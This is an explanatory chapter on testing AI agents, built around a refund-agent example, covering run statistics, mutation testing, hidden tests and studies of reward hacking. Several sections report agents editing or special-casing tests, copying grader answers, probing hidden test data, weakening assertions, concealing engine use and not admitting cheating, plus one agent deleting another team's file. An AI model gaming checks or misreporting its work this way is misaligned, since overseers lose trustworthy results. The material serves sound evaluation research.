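### Copies, unusual customers and other broken assumptions

The bounds assume that runs are independent and that their inputs have the same mix as real requests. Suppose a tester rewords Ana's request in 50 ways, all describing an $80 order that arrived 12 days ago, and the agent passes all 50 tests. If the agent handles that order correctly in one wording, it will probably do so in most of the others, so the results don't show that the failure rate for refund requests in general is below 5.8%. If all the versions always passed or failed together, the 50 runs would count as one and the bound would be 95%.

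Survey statisticians have an approximate correction for groups of related cases:

effective runs = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of copies in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose 300 runs come from 30 situations, each worded ten ways. The effective number of runs is 300 if ρ = 0 but only 30 if ρ = 1, and with 30 the bound is 9.5%.

Even independent runs can give a misleading failure rate if the simulated customers differ from real ones. Suppose 5% of real requests concern orders that came in two parcels, and the agent mishandles all of them. If the simulated customers have only single-parcel orders, the agent could pass 300 runs. The calculation would then give a failure rate below 1%, while the true rate is at least 5%. Another 3,000 runs with the same customers would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Real customers may also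 change their minds halfway through or give false dates, which a polite simulated customer might never do. *Bellman Language Models* notes that the count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes. It should also restart after a change to the model or prompt, because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

A run counts towards a clause only if it gives the agent a chance to break that clause. If 20 of the 300 runs include a request for more than $200, only those 20 count towards clause 3, and the bound is about 14%. The bound also rises if the oracle misses failures. With a judge that catches 80% of failures, a bound of 1% becomes 1.25%.

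### How consistent agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks: GAIA, which sets research tasks that need the web and files, and 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified answers. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with faults in 20% of tool calls, and with changed data formats. Their 12 metrics fall into four groups:

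| Group | What the metrics compare |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, actions, order of actions and costs across identical runs |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed formats or paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence and its actual success |
| Safety | How often runs break a rule, and how much harm the violations could do |

Outcome consistency for one task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. In one example, an airline agent approves the same refund request in three runs out of five, which gives (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and five give 1. Five failures also give 1, so an agent that is always wrong can have a high score.

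Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, so that good averages can't hide rare but serious harm. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.87. Two agents with accuracies of 66.5% and 27.6% both score 0.69 for outcome consistency.

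From run to run, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose (scores of 0.77 to 0.90) than in the order (0.58 to 0.78). The refund agent might therefore verify Ana before the refund in one run and after it in the next. Many models also had more trouble with paraphrases than with technical faults. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common safety violations on τ-bench, according to a model judge.

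The study doesn't measure rare failures. After five clean runs, a task's failure rate could still be as high as 45%. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one surrounding program per benchmark, and several newer models have come out since. An early version of their consistency formula wrongly gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Readers spotted the mistake, and the figures here come from the corrected version. A team that writes its own metric can catch such mistakes by calculating a simple case by hand, such as four passes in five runs.

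*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or visual details but keep the logic. The researchers gave every question to 18 models six times and calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family right, with four attempts at each of its four questions.

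| Model | Single attempt correct | All 16 attempts in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five best models in the test were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts but averaged only 86% when all 16 attempts in a family had to be correct. Small differences in accuracy also grew under this stricter requirement, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and 29.4 points on whole families.

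The fall would have been larger if failures had been independent. GPT-6.2 Astra's score over 16 attempts would then have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, but its failures were concentrated on a few questions that it repeatedly got wrong. On average across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed all six times and half from questions with mixed results. Repeating a test exposes the mixed results, but finding a fault that occurs every time in an untested situation requires new questions.

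Variants were a good source of new questions. Among the top 12 models, most families with a failure had failures on only one question, and the correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20. At that correlation, the 300 runs in the earlier example (30 situations in ten wordings each) would be worth roughly 107 to 166 independent runs. Rewordings that leave every fact unchanged may be worth less, because some of the variants here also changed the answer.

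The benchmark probably overstates everyday failure rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. It also tests single replies without tools. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers, which matters little for an agent that works in text. On families without images, the top nine models scored between 83% and 97%. But a refund takes several model calls, and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result.

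### Setting the number of runs by harm

Before choosing a number of runs, the shop has to decide what failure rate it can tolerate. At 10,000 refund conversations a month, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures, far too many if each one pays an impostor. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, so the shop could accept a higher rate if an employee approved every refund before it was paid.

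Testing becomes impractical for the worst harms. Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that rate by the rule of three would take about three billion hours without such a failure. If the agent could do comparable damage to the shop, the team should remove that ability, for example by limiting total daily refunds in the payment code.

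The rates below are suggestions for the shop. The run counts come from the zero-failure bound at 95% confidence and include only runs that give the agent a chance to break the rule.

| Harm from one failure | Example | Highest tolerable failure rate | Clean runs needed | If a run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | A correct refusal with a muddled reason | 10% | 29 | Accept one failure if the team planned 46 runs |
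| Inconvenience that staff can put right | Ana never hears the outcome | 5% | 59 | Accept one failure if the team planned 93 runs |
| Limited loss of money | A refund 41 days after delivery | 1% | 299 | Fix the agent and restart the count |
| Fraud or loss of privacy | A refund to an impostor, or Ben's address sent to Ana | 0.1% | About 3,000 | Fix the agent and restart the count |
| Damage the shop could not recover from | Thousands of wrong refunds in one night | 0.001% or lower | At least 300,000 | Make the action impossible in code, whatever the test results |

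## Measuring whether the tests catch a faulty agent

Running the same tests more times gives a better estimate of how often the agent passes them, but it can't show which faults they miss. One way to find out is to write tests that the agent's builder never uses. Another is mutation testing, an old method in which testers deliberately put faults into a program and count how many the tests detect.

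Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, uses both behavioural assertions and forbidden-pattern checks while building an agent from a written specification. The survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) also covers a separate method abbreviated TDAD, which deals with regressions when agents edit code.

### How TDAD builds an agent and its tests

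The specification lists the agent's tools, its policies in order of priority, and a decision tree with the action required at each branch. It gives examples for ambiguous words and names faults that the tests ought to detect. It also requires the agent to end each turn with a structured reply that states its decision, so that code can check the result without a model judge. TDAD then works in five steps:

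1. A coding agent called TestSmith writes tests from the specification. It writes a basic case for each end point of the decision tree, then adds rewordings and pairs of inputs that differ in one condition (the three test types from CheckList). Every expected result must follow from a clause that TestSmith can cite.
2. TestSmith makes the basic cases visible and reserves most of the rewordings, paired inputs and boundary cases as hidden tests. Between 30% and 60% of the tests are hidden.
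3. A second coding agent, PromptSmith, runs the visible tests, groups the failures by cause and edits the prompt to fix the largest group. It can also rewrite tool descriptions, for example by expanding "Verify user identity" into an instruction to call the tool before any change to an account. It repeats this until every visible test passes or it has used six rounds.
4. The finished agent takes the hidden tests. PromptSmith works in a container that doesn't hold them, and it cannot edit the visible ones.
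5. A third coding agent, MutationSmith, writes a broken version of the finished prompt for each fault named in the specification, without seeing any tests. A separate probe checks that the fault really changes the agent's behaviour. If five attempts fail to produce a change, TDAD excludes that fault. The visible tests then run on the remaining broken versions.

Two formulas summarise the results:

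hidden pass rate = hidden tests that the finished agent passes ÷ all hidden tests

mutation score = broken versions that fail at least one visible test ÷ broken versions whose behaviour changed

The hidden pass rate measures the agent, and the mutation score measures the visible tests. The whole process usually took 30 to 60 minutes and cost $2 to $3 for each version of a specification.

### The fault that no visible test caught

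One of Rehan's four example agents helps on-call engineers during computer outages. It must gather evidence before acting, alert people according to the severity of the incident, and follow the relevant runbook, a written procedure for dealing with a particular problem.

MutationSmith wrote seven broken versions of this agent's first prompt, and all seven changed its behaviour. The visible tests caught six, including one that failed to alert staff to the most severe incidents and one that acted before gathering evidence. The seventh version skipped the runbook lookup but passed every visible test, so the mutation score was 6 ÷ 7, or 85.7%.

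An agent could therefore have passed the whole visible suite while giving advice on an outage without opening the procedure for it. The same fault survived in both successful runs, although TestSmith wrote new tests for each. This suggests TestSmith tended to overlook the requirement, though two runs are too few to be sure. In the data-analysis agent, a fault that made the agent invent numbers survived in only one of three runs.

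The agent's hidden pass rate of 95.2% gave little sign of the gap in the tests. The faulty version that passed the tests was more useful because it showed that they needed to check the trace for a lookup of the right runbook before any recommendation. The tests that TestSmith wrote for the revised specification caught the fault.

### Why the revised agents' hidden pass rate matters most

Rehan ran 24 trials, three for the first version of each agent and three for a revised version. Each revision made two or three related changes, such as adding a tool and tightening a policy. For the revised versions, PromptSmith started from the first version's prompt. The hidden pass rates below cover only the agents that passed every visible test.

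| Agent | First versions that passed all visible tests | Their hidden pass rate | Revised versions that passed all visible tests | Their hidden pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 3 of 3 | 97.6% | 2 of 3 | 62.5% |
| Data analysis | 3 of 3 | 96.6% | 2 of 3 | 88.3% |
| Incident response | 2 of 3 | 95.2% | 2 of 3 | 80.3% |
| Expense approval | 3 of 3 | 99.2% | 1 of 3 | 81.8% |
| All four | 11 of 12 | 97.3% | 7 of 12 | 77.7% |

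The lowest hidden pass rate in any successful run was 51.1%. It must belong to a revised customer-service agent, given the averages and spreads that Rehan reports. That agent passed about 53 visible tests and then failed roughly 21 of 43 hidden ones.

Every agent in these averages scored 100% on the visible tests, so a team that looked only at those tests could not have told the 51% agent from one that scored 99%. The 78% average is the more relevant warning because most work on an agent in use is revision. For example, a shop writes its first refund prompt once, then changes it whenever the policy changes or a customer finds a fault.

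The team wouldn't have seen the problem in the mutation score either, because the visible tests caught every broken version in all seven successful revisions. But Rehan used the same list of faults before and after each revision, so no broken version could target a behaviour that only the revised agent had. For example, no fault matched the customer-service agent's new duty to flag abuse. A team that adds a clause to its contract should also add a broken version for that clause.

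The revised agents kept most of their old behaviour, passing 97.2% of a separate group of tests for behaviour that was supposed to stay the same. PromptSmith had not seen these tests during the revision. The failures were therefore probably concentrated in the new requirements or in the tests for them.

A low hidden pass rate can mean that the builder fitted the prompt too closely to the visible tests, but the hidden tests may also just be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, therefore compares the agents' gap between visible and hidden scores with the gap for a fixed reference design. On one building-design task, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the reference's, and about half of that excess was related to building size.

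TDAD has no reference agent for such a comparison, and it deliberately puts the rewordings and boundary cases in the hidden tests. But the first versions had the same kind of split and averaged 97%, so harder test types alone are unlikely to explain the fall. Mistakes in the hidden tests could explain some of it. Two revised runs failed because TestSmith had written visible tests that contradicted each other. Somebody will notice a contradiction like that because it stops the build, but a wrong hidden test only lowers the score and could go unnoticed.

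### How far to trust TDAD's figures

The averages leave out the six runs in which the agent never passed all its visible tests. Logs survive for four of these runs, and in each the agent was only one or two tests short. In some runs, getting one test to pass made another fail, which Rehan attributes to ambiguous wording in the specification. With more rounds or a clarification from a person, these agents might have passed all the visible tests, but nobody knows how they would have done on the hidden ones.

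TDAD also excluded the 13% of planned faults that didn't change the agent's behaviour. The prompt may have been robust to some of these. Others may have been real weaknesses that MutationSmith failed to reproduce. Counting every excluded fault as missed would lower a mutation score of 100% to 87%.

The number of faults is also small. Suppose the tests detect all seven broken versions of an agent. If those seven were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, the 95% upper bound on the share of faults the tests miss would still be about 35%. The sample isn't random, because somebody chose the faults for the specification.

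Chance failures can raise the mutation score too. TDAD counts a broken version as detected if any visible test fails, and it doesn't rerun failed tests. If each of 47 visible tests fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, at least one will fail in about 38% of runs. Some of the reported detections may therefore be due to chance.

Rehan tried only four specifications and used one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in every role. That model is now old, and a newer one might write better tests or find subtler ways to pass them. Rehan also didn't switch off one safeguard at a time, so we can't tell from the results how much each contributes.

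The hidden tests come from the same specification and the same author as the visible ones, which limits them more than their number does. If TestSmith takes "30 days of delivery" to mean 30 days from the first parcel, it will probably do so in both sets. PromptSmith will then build an agent that follows this reading. The agent may pass every hidden test, but it will still refuse customers who are entitled to a refund. TestSmith also avoided writing abusive or profane messages, even for tests of how an agent handles abuse, and Rehan recommends that people write those tests.

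A team can also use a hidden test for measurement only once. For agents in production, Rehan suggests moving failed hidden tests into the visible set and rebuilding. This helps fix the fault, but the builder can then fit the prompt to those tests, so the team needs new hidden tests to measure the result.

### Scoring an agent on users its builder never saw

PromptSmith receives an agent whose requirements are already written down. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI developer a harder job. The developer must build a complete customer-service agent from the records a business might keep, such as handbooks, email threads, spreadsheets and call recordings. In some tasks it can also question a simulated client who knows rules that the records omit.

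The benchmark then puts the agent in conversation with simulated users whom the developer has never encountered. As in τ-bench, a task passes if the final database and the information given to the user are right. The developer's score is:

score = max(0, average result on the held-out tasks − budget penalty)

The penalty is the proportion by which the average cost of a conversation exceeds the budget. One developer's agent had an average result of 0.49 but cost three times the budget, so it scored zero.

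Across 53 tasks, the best developer, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, scored 23.9%. Agents built by an expert with a model's help scored 82.2%, though the expert already knew the true requirements. Each developer built each agent only once, and stronger models have come out since. Claude Opus 5 scored 72.8% in retail but 5.9% in banking. The banking policy contains 2,969 facts, compared with 85 to 155 in the other fields. On the largest banking tasks, the developers searched about 1,700 files by keyword and opened fewer than 80.

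The developers could write their own simulated users and tests before submitting, but they based these on the same incomplete understanding as the agent. One developer couldn't find a document that the records cited, so it invented the missing rule, wrote a test for it and adjusted the agent until the test passed. In six runs, the developer weakened a failing assertion instead of fixing the agent.

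Asking about requirements seems to have helped more. On tasks with a client, developers that asked no questions averaged 0.16, while those that asked at least four averaged 0.50. Better developers may ask more questions, so the difference doesn't show how much the questions contributed.

The results also support TDAD's practice of storing hidden tests where the builder can't reach them. Depending on the developer, between 17% and 42% of runs included an attempt to find the hidden data or examine the grader. Every attempt failed because the data was not on the machine.

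The held-out users in τ^τ-bench test the real policy, whereas TDAD's hidden tests depend on their author's interpretation of it. A shop can get some of the same benefit by asking experienced refund staff to write the hidden tests from the contract and past customer conversations, without seeing the agent's prompt or the visible tests.

### Other ways to find missing tests

According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent test suite is sufficient. Researchers proposed several measures in 2026, but a suite can score high on one yet have a gap that another would reveal.

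Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured it for ten popular open-source agents, concentrating on the ordinary code that handles the model's output. On average, the developers' own tests ran 44% of those lines and detected 33.6% of the faults that the researchers inserted. About 38% of the faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran, but no test failed. The tests for Kimi Code, the best-tested agent, ran 93% of the lines but caught only 71% of the faults.

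Detecting artificial faults doesn't guarantee that a suite will detect real ones. Xiong and colleagues built a test generator that improved mutation scores more than any of the four tools they compared it with. Its tests still caught only 43 of 250 real bugs from the agents' histories, though the best of the other tools caught two.

Tests can also run all the code without checking every requirement. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* gives the example of a booking system whose tests run every line but never check refunds. On two collections of programming problems, tests written to cover the prompt's requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests written to cover the code. These tests checked model-generated code, so the advantage may differ for agents.

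Prohibitions need a stricter definition of coverage. In *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) count a ban on a tool as tested only if a run produces evidence that the ban took effect, such as a refusal or a blocked call. They tried to provoke a violation of each of 248 bans in ten systems of cooperating agents and succeeded for 23 of them.

In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026), the same two researchers put 1,084 faults into those ten systems. To reduce the effect of chance, they ran each test three times and counted a fault as detected only if at least two runs differed from the original system's usual behaviour. Of three simple test suites that imitate common practice, the best detected 71.7% of the faults that changed how the agents worked together, but only 55.9% of the faults that let an agent use a forbidden tool.

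In one system for airline passengers, the fault gave an agent that answers common questions the ability to change seats. The agent only sometimes did so unprompted, so an ordinary test could easily miss the fault. A test that asked the agent to change a seat exposed it. A fourth suite, with a test aimed at every rule, detected every fault, but the researchers had counted only faults that such tests could detect. All the agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and weaker model.

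These methods look for gaps in the testing of code or rules that a team already has. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, look for dangerous situations that a safety benchmark leaves out. Their audit has four steps:

1. A model turns each unsafe case in the benchmark into a rule that would have prevented it.
2. An algorithm and a human reviewer reduce these rules to a short list that still makes every benchmark case safe.
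3. A model works out which series of tool calls a user might trigger and how each could go wrong, then turns these into 500 new scenarios.
4. The agent attempts the scenarios as the researchers add the rules to its prompt one at a time. A scenario drops out as soon as a model judge labels the result safe.

The uncovered rate is the share of scenarios that are still unsafe after the last rule. In one such scenario, an agent replied to the correct email about an invoice but took the payment link from a different email, which could have been malicious. The rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across 12 environments from three benchmarks, tested with three older models.

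The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the same email environment, it was 56.4% for an agent running on GPT-4o mini and 9.8% for one on GPT-5. A stronger model can apply a rule to a situation the rule doesn't mention, and a weaker one may ignore a rule that clearly applies. Comparisons between benchmarks should therefore use the same model.

The third step is useful even without the rest of the audit. A tester can go through the refund agent's tool calls and ask what could go wrong at each one. For example, `find_order` might return two $80 orders for Ana, and the agent might refund the wrong one without asking which she meant, a case that none of the shop's tests covers.

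### Three broken versions of the refund agent

Rehan recommends choosing faults that a careless developer might introduce, that break an important rule, and that a probe can confirm. The shop could start with three such faults, each made by changing one instruction in the finished prompt. The results here are invented to show the possible outcomes.

| Broken version | Changed instruction | What the probe looks for | Result |
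|---|---|---|---|
| A. Weak identity check | "A customer who knows the order number counts as verified." | A caller gives only Ana's order number and receives a refund | The probe confirms the fault, and the wrong-date-of-birth test fails |
| B. Wrong starting date | "Count the 30 days from dispatch." | Ana's order left the warehouse 33 days ago and arrived 28 days ago, and the agent refuses a refund | The probe confirms the fault, and every test passes |
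| C. Open records | "Answer questions about any order." | Ana asks where Ben's order went, and the agent gives her his address | The agent still refuses, so the probe can't confirm a fault |

TDAD's formula gives a mutation score of 1 ÷ 2, or 50%, because it excludes version C. With so few versions, reporting one detected, one missed and one unconfirmed is more informative.

For version A, a tester should read the trace to confirm that the agent accepted the order number as proof of identity. If the test failed because a tool timed out, it didn't detect the fault. The team should also run the test several times on both the original agent and the broken one. If the two fail at similar rates, the test isn't distinguishing between them. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adds an "inconclusive" verdict for cases with too few runs to tell. The shop can also put faults in the agent's tools, model or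 context information, as Bhardwaj does, and not only in its prompt.

Version B passes the shop's tests because they use orders that arrived 12 and 31 days ago, and counting from dispatch gives the right decision for both. The team can turn the probe into the missing test by reversing its expected result, so that an order that arrived 28 days ago and left the warehouse 33 days ago must produce a refund. Before adding the test, the team should check that the original agent passes it and version B fails. Once the builder can see this test, the hidden set needs a different one, such as a test with an order that spent two weeks with the courier and arrived 25 days ago.

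Version C may show that the model protects Ben's address regardless of the prompt. This is reassuring about the current agent, but it doesn't show whether the privacy test works, and the shop may later switch to a model that follows the bad instruction. As with any canary, the team can test the check by leaking Ben's address on purpose.

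## Finding passes that were gamed

A test suite that catches every deliberately broken agent can still pass one that games it. Gaming means satisfying a check by a route that its author did not intend and that leaves the contract unmet. It can happen in three ways, each with its own remedy:

- The agent under test takes a shortcut during the run. If a test of clause 1 only searches the handover note for "identity confirmed", the refund agent can write those words without calling `verify_identity`. The team should check better evidence, such as the trace.
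- The builder fits the prompt to the tests. If the visible tests use orders that arrived 12 and 31 days ago, a prompt that covers only those two cases will pass. Hidden tests are the main way to find this.
- Training rewards whatever the check accepts. The model learns any behaviour that raises its score, including behaviour that the check's author would reject. The team has to examine the check before training starts.

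Researchers often call all of these reward hacking, after the rewards used in training. Many also call an agent's shortcuts cheating, whether or not the agent intended to deceive.

### Kinds of shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) sorts shortcuts into six kinds. Most could occur at the shop, either in the refund agent or in a coding agent that builds it.

| Kind of shortcut | Possible example at the shop |
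|---|---|
| Using leaked answers | The builder reads the expected results from the grader's files |
| Tampering with the evaluation | The builder edits a test |
| Skipping required steps | The refund agent says it has verified Ana but never did |
| Exploiting how a check reads output | A reply contains "$80" but doesn't say what happened to it |
| Special-casing the visible tests | The prompt has a rule that applies only to the customer in the test |
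| Disrupting the evaluation | The builder's code makes the scoring program crash |

The refund agent has four tools and no access to files, so its shortcuts will mostly be skipped steps and false statements. The builder has many more ways to take shortcuts.

Thaman tested 13 models, all now old, on multi-step tasks that they could solve honestly. The share of runs in which a model took a shortcut ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, OpenAI's o3 found the grader's answer file and copied the answers. They were correct, so a check on the output alone would have passed the run. Thaman therefore scores correctness and shortcuts separately.

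When Thaman removed that file from the workspace, the same agent solved the task honestly. Simple restrictions like this cut the rate of shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, or 88% in relative terms, without reducing success. Models with shortcut rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder versions of the tasks, so an audit that uses only easy cases may miss the problem.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

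Somebody usually has to judge whether a pass was honest, and the judge can be wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by changing the tests to contradict the written task. The agent's instructions tell it to follow the written task, so an honest solution fails and every pass is a violation.

The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, in which agents fix real bugs. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to change the tests in two ways. If a function should return 4 for an input of 2, a one-off change makes the test expect 5 instead. A conflicting change keeps the original test and adds a copy that expects 5.

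A changed test is useful only if no honest solution can pass it. For the bug fixes, the researchers ran the known correct solution and an empty one against each changed test, and dropped the test if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of bug-fix tasks with one-off changes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 48%. With conflicting changes, the rates were 54% for GPT-5, 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. The models cheated much less on short problems, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of those with one-off changes. All eight models in the study are old, but a team can use the same method on any new model.

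The models also cheated in different ways. With conflicting changes, more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder was editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased the test inputs and used subtler tricks in the code under test. A team that looked only for edited test files would therefore miss much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

### Instructions, access and a way to stop

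The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often the agent cheated. The loosest prompt told the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw and not write code just to pass. Both prohibited editing the tests. The figures below are cheating rates on tasks with conflicting changes.

| Change | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
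|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest instructions instead of loose ones | Short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| | Bug fixes | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| An option to stop and flag the task for a person | Bug fixes | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| | Bug fixes | o3 | 49% | 12% |

GPT-5's 92% cheating rate overstates how readily the model would defy a clear rule, because an instruction to pass every test conflicts with the specification. But GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of bug fixes under the strict instructions, and ambiguity is a poor explanation for that. The option to stop may have helped because it gave the agent an honest way to finish, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

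Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. Read-only access preserved most of the benefit of seeing the tests and prevented agents from editing them, but it didn't prevent special-casing. Allowing several submissions raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%.

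An apparent cheat is sometimes a reasonable reading of an unclear rule. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra plays chess in a test of "your ability". The model used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model used the engine in none of five games. Five games is a small sample, but the change is too large to put down to chance. In the first 20 games, the model's final output never disclosed that it had used the engine. A team that accepts the model's reading of the rule could still count that omission as a fault.

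Clear instructions don't always stop models from cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 traces. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs when given no instruction about cheating. A prompt that listed the prohibited actions and threatened automatic failure reduced this to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, but each model tried each task only once per prompt, so some of these increases may be due to chance.

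The audit also shows how much cheating can inflate a score:

honest success rate = pass rate × (1 − share of passes that involved cheating)

With no instruction, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, and 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. The models therefore passed 26.1% of tasks without cheating (0.415 × 0.629).

### What the lowest cheating rates rest on

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs with cheating, averaged across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 1.1%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20.

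The 0.8% comes from very few runs in which the agent cheated. The 25 scenario rates must add up to about 20% to average 0.8%, so one scenario in which the agent cheated in a fifth of its runs would be enough. Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so this could be a single run. The exact number of cheating runs is uncertain because some scenarios must have more than five runs. If every scenario had five, the 1.1% score would be impossible because all scores would be multiples of 0.8%.

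The order of the best models is therefore unreliable. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. But chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, since the higher score is equivalent to cheating in every run of more than 15 scenarios.

Gray Swan's definition also covers more than gamed checks. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. This is bad conduct, but it differs from passing an impossible test, which is what *ImpossibleBench* measures, so the tracker's rates aren't comparable with that paper's. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers.

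The cheating rates from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are based on more cases of cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model on cybersecurity tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs (about 67) and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% (about 43).

AISI also asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't consistently acknowledge attempts to cheat, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but either way, asking the agent is not a reliable way to find gamed passes.

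### Repairing checks before an agent exploits them

A team can also check whether its tests would accept a shortcut if an agent looked for one. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) took 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line work and told three models to pass each task without solving it. The models saw the task description but not the scoring code.

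The three models used shortcuts to pass 323 tasks, or 16%. A model judge separated shortcuts from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 tasks it flagged. The true number could be higher, since another model might find shortcuts that these three missed. Many tasks could be gamed in several ways. In one, the agent had to set up a virtual display, and the models passed by faking three different pieces of the evidence the test examined, so fixing one weakness would have left the other two.

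The researchers therefore repair each task in a loop:

1. A solver, which is an agent trying to do the task honestly, attempts the original task up to four times. The loop excludes tasks that it can't solve.
2. A hacker agent tries to pass without doing the work. It has up to three attempts per round and can read the scoring code, which helps a weaker model find openings that a stronger one might find without it.
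3. A fixer agent changes the scoring code to reject the successful shortcut. If it decides that the solution was honest, it changes nothing.
4. The solver tries the task again. If it passes, the change stays. If it fails, the loop discards the change and sends the fixer the record of the failure.
5. The loop repeats until the hacker finds nothing more or has used ten rounds.

Without step 4, the fixer could stop every attack by rejecting everything. Even with step 4, the quality of the honest solutions matters. On KernelBench, where the task is to write fast programs for graphics chips, the researchers saved money by using one reference solution instead of a solver agent. The fixer then blocked a legitimate way of loading custom code, and nobody noticed at the time because the reference solution didn't use it.

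The hacker and fixer ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers then tested the repaired tasks against stronger models, some of which received descriptions of published shortcuts. Each cell gives the attackers' success rate before and after the repairs.

| Attacker | KernelBench | Terminal Bench (77 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with published shortcuts | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
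| Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% → 0% | – |

The KernelBench tasks all use the same scoring code, so the loop could combine fixes from many tasks. The researchers measured the result on one of those tasks. Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, which probably explains the smaller improvement. The shop's suite is more like Terminal Bench because it has separate checks for each clause, so one round of repairs is unlikely to remove every way to game it.

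### Auditing the passes

Finding out which shortcuts agents took requires examining their traces, because an attack only shows which shortcuts a test allows. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing traces from five benchmarks. They call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect a real solution, which makes it a false pass in the terms used here. They count an unearned pass as a violation only if the trace shows a way around the evaluation, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and an effect, or intended effect, on the grade. Other unearned passes may only show that the test was weak.

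Code first scans each trace for warning signs, such as a command that reads a project's history. A model judge then reads the trace and gives a verdict, and a second judge argues against that verdict. If the two judges disagree, another model decides. Disagreements changed 7.9% of the verdicts.

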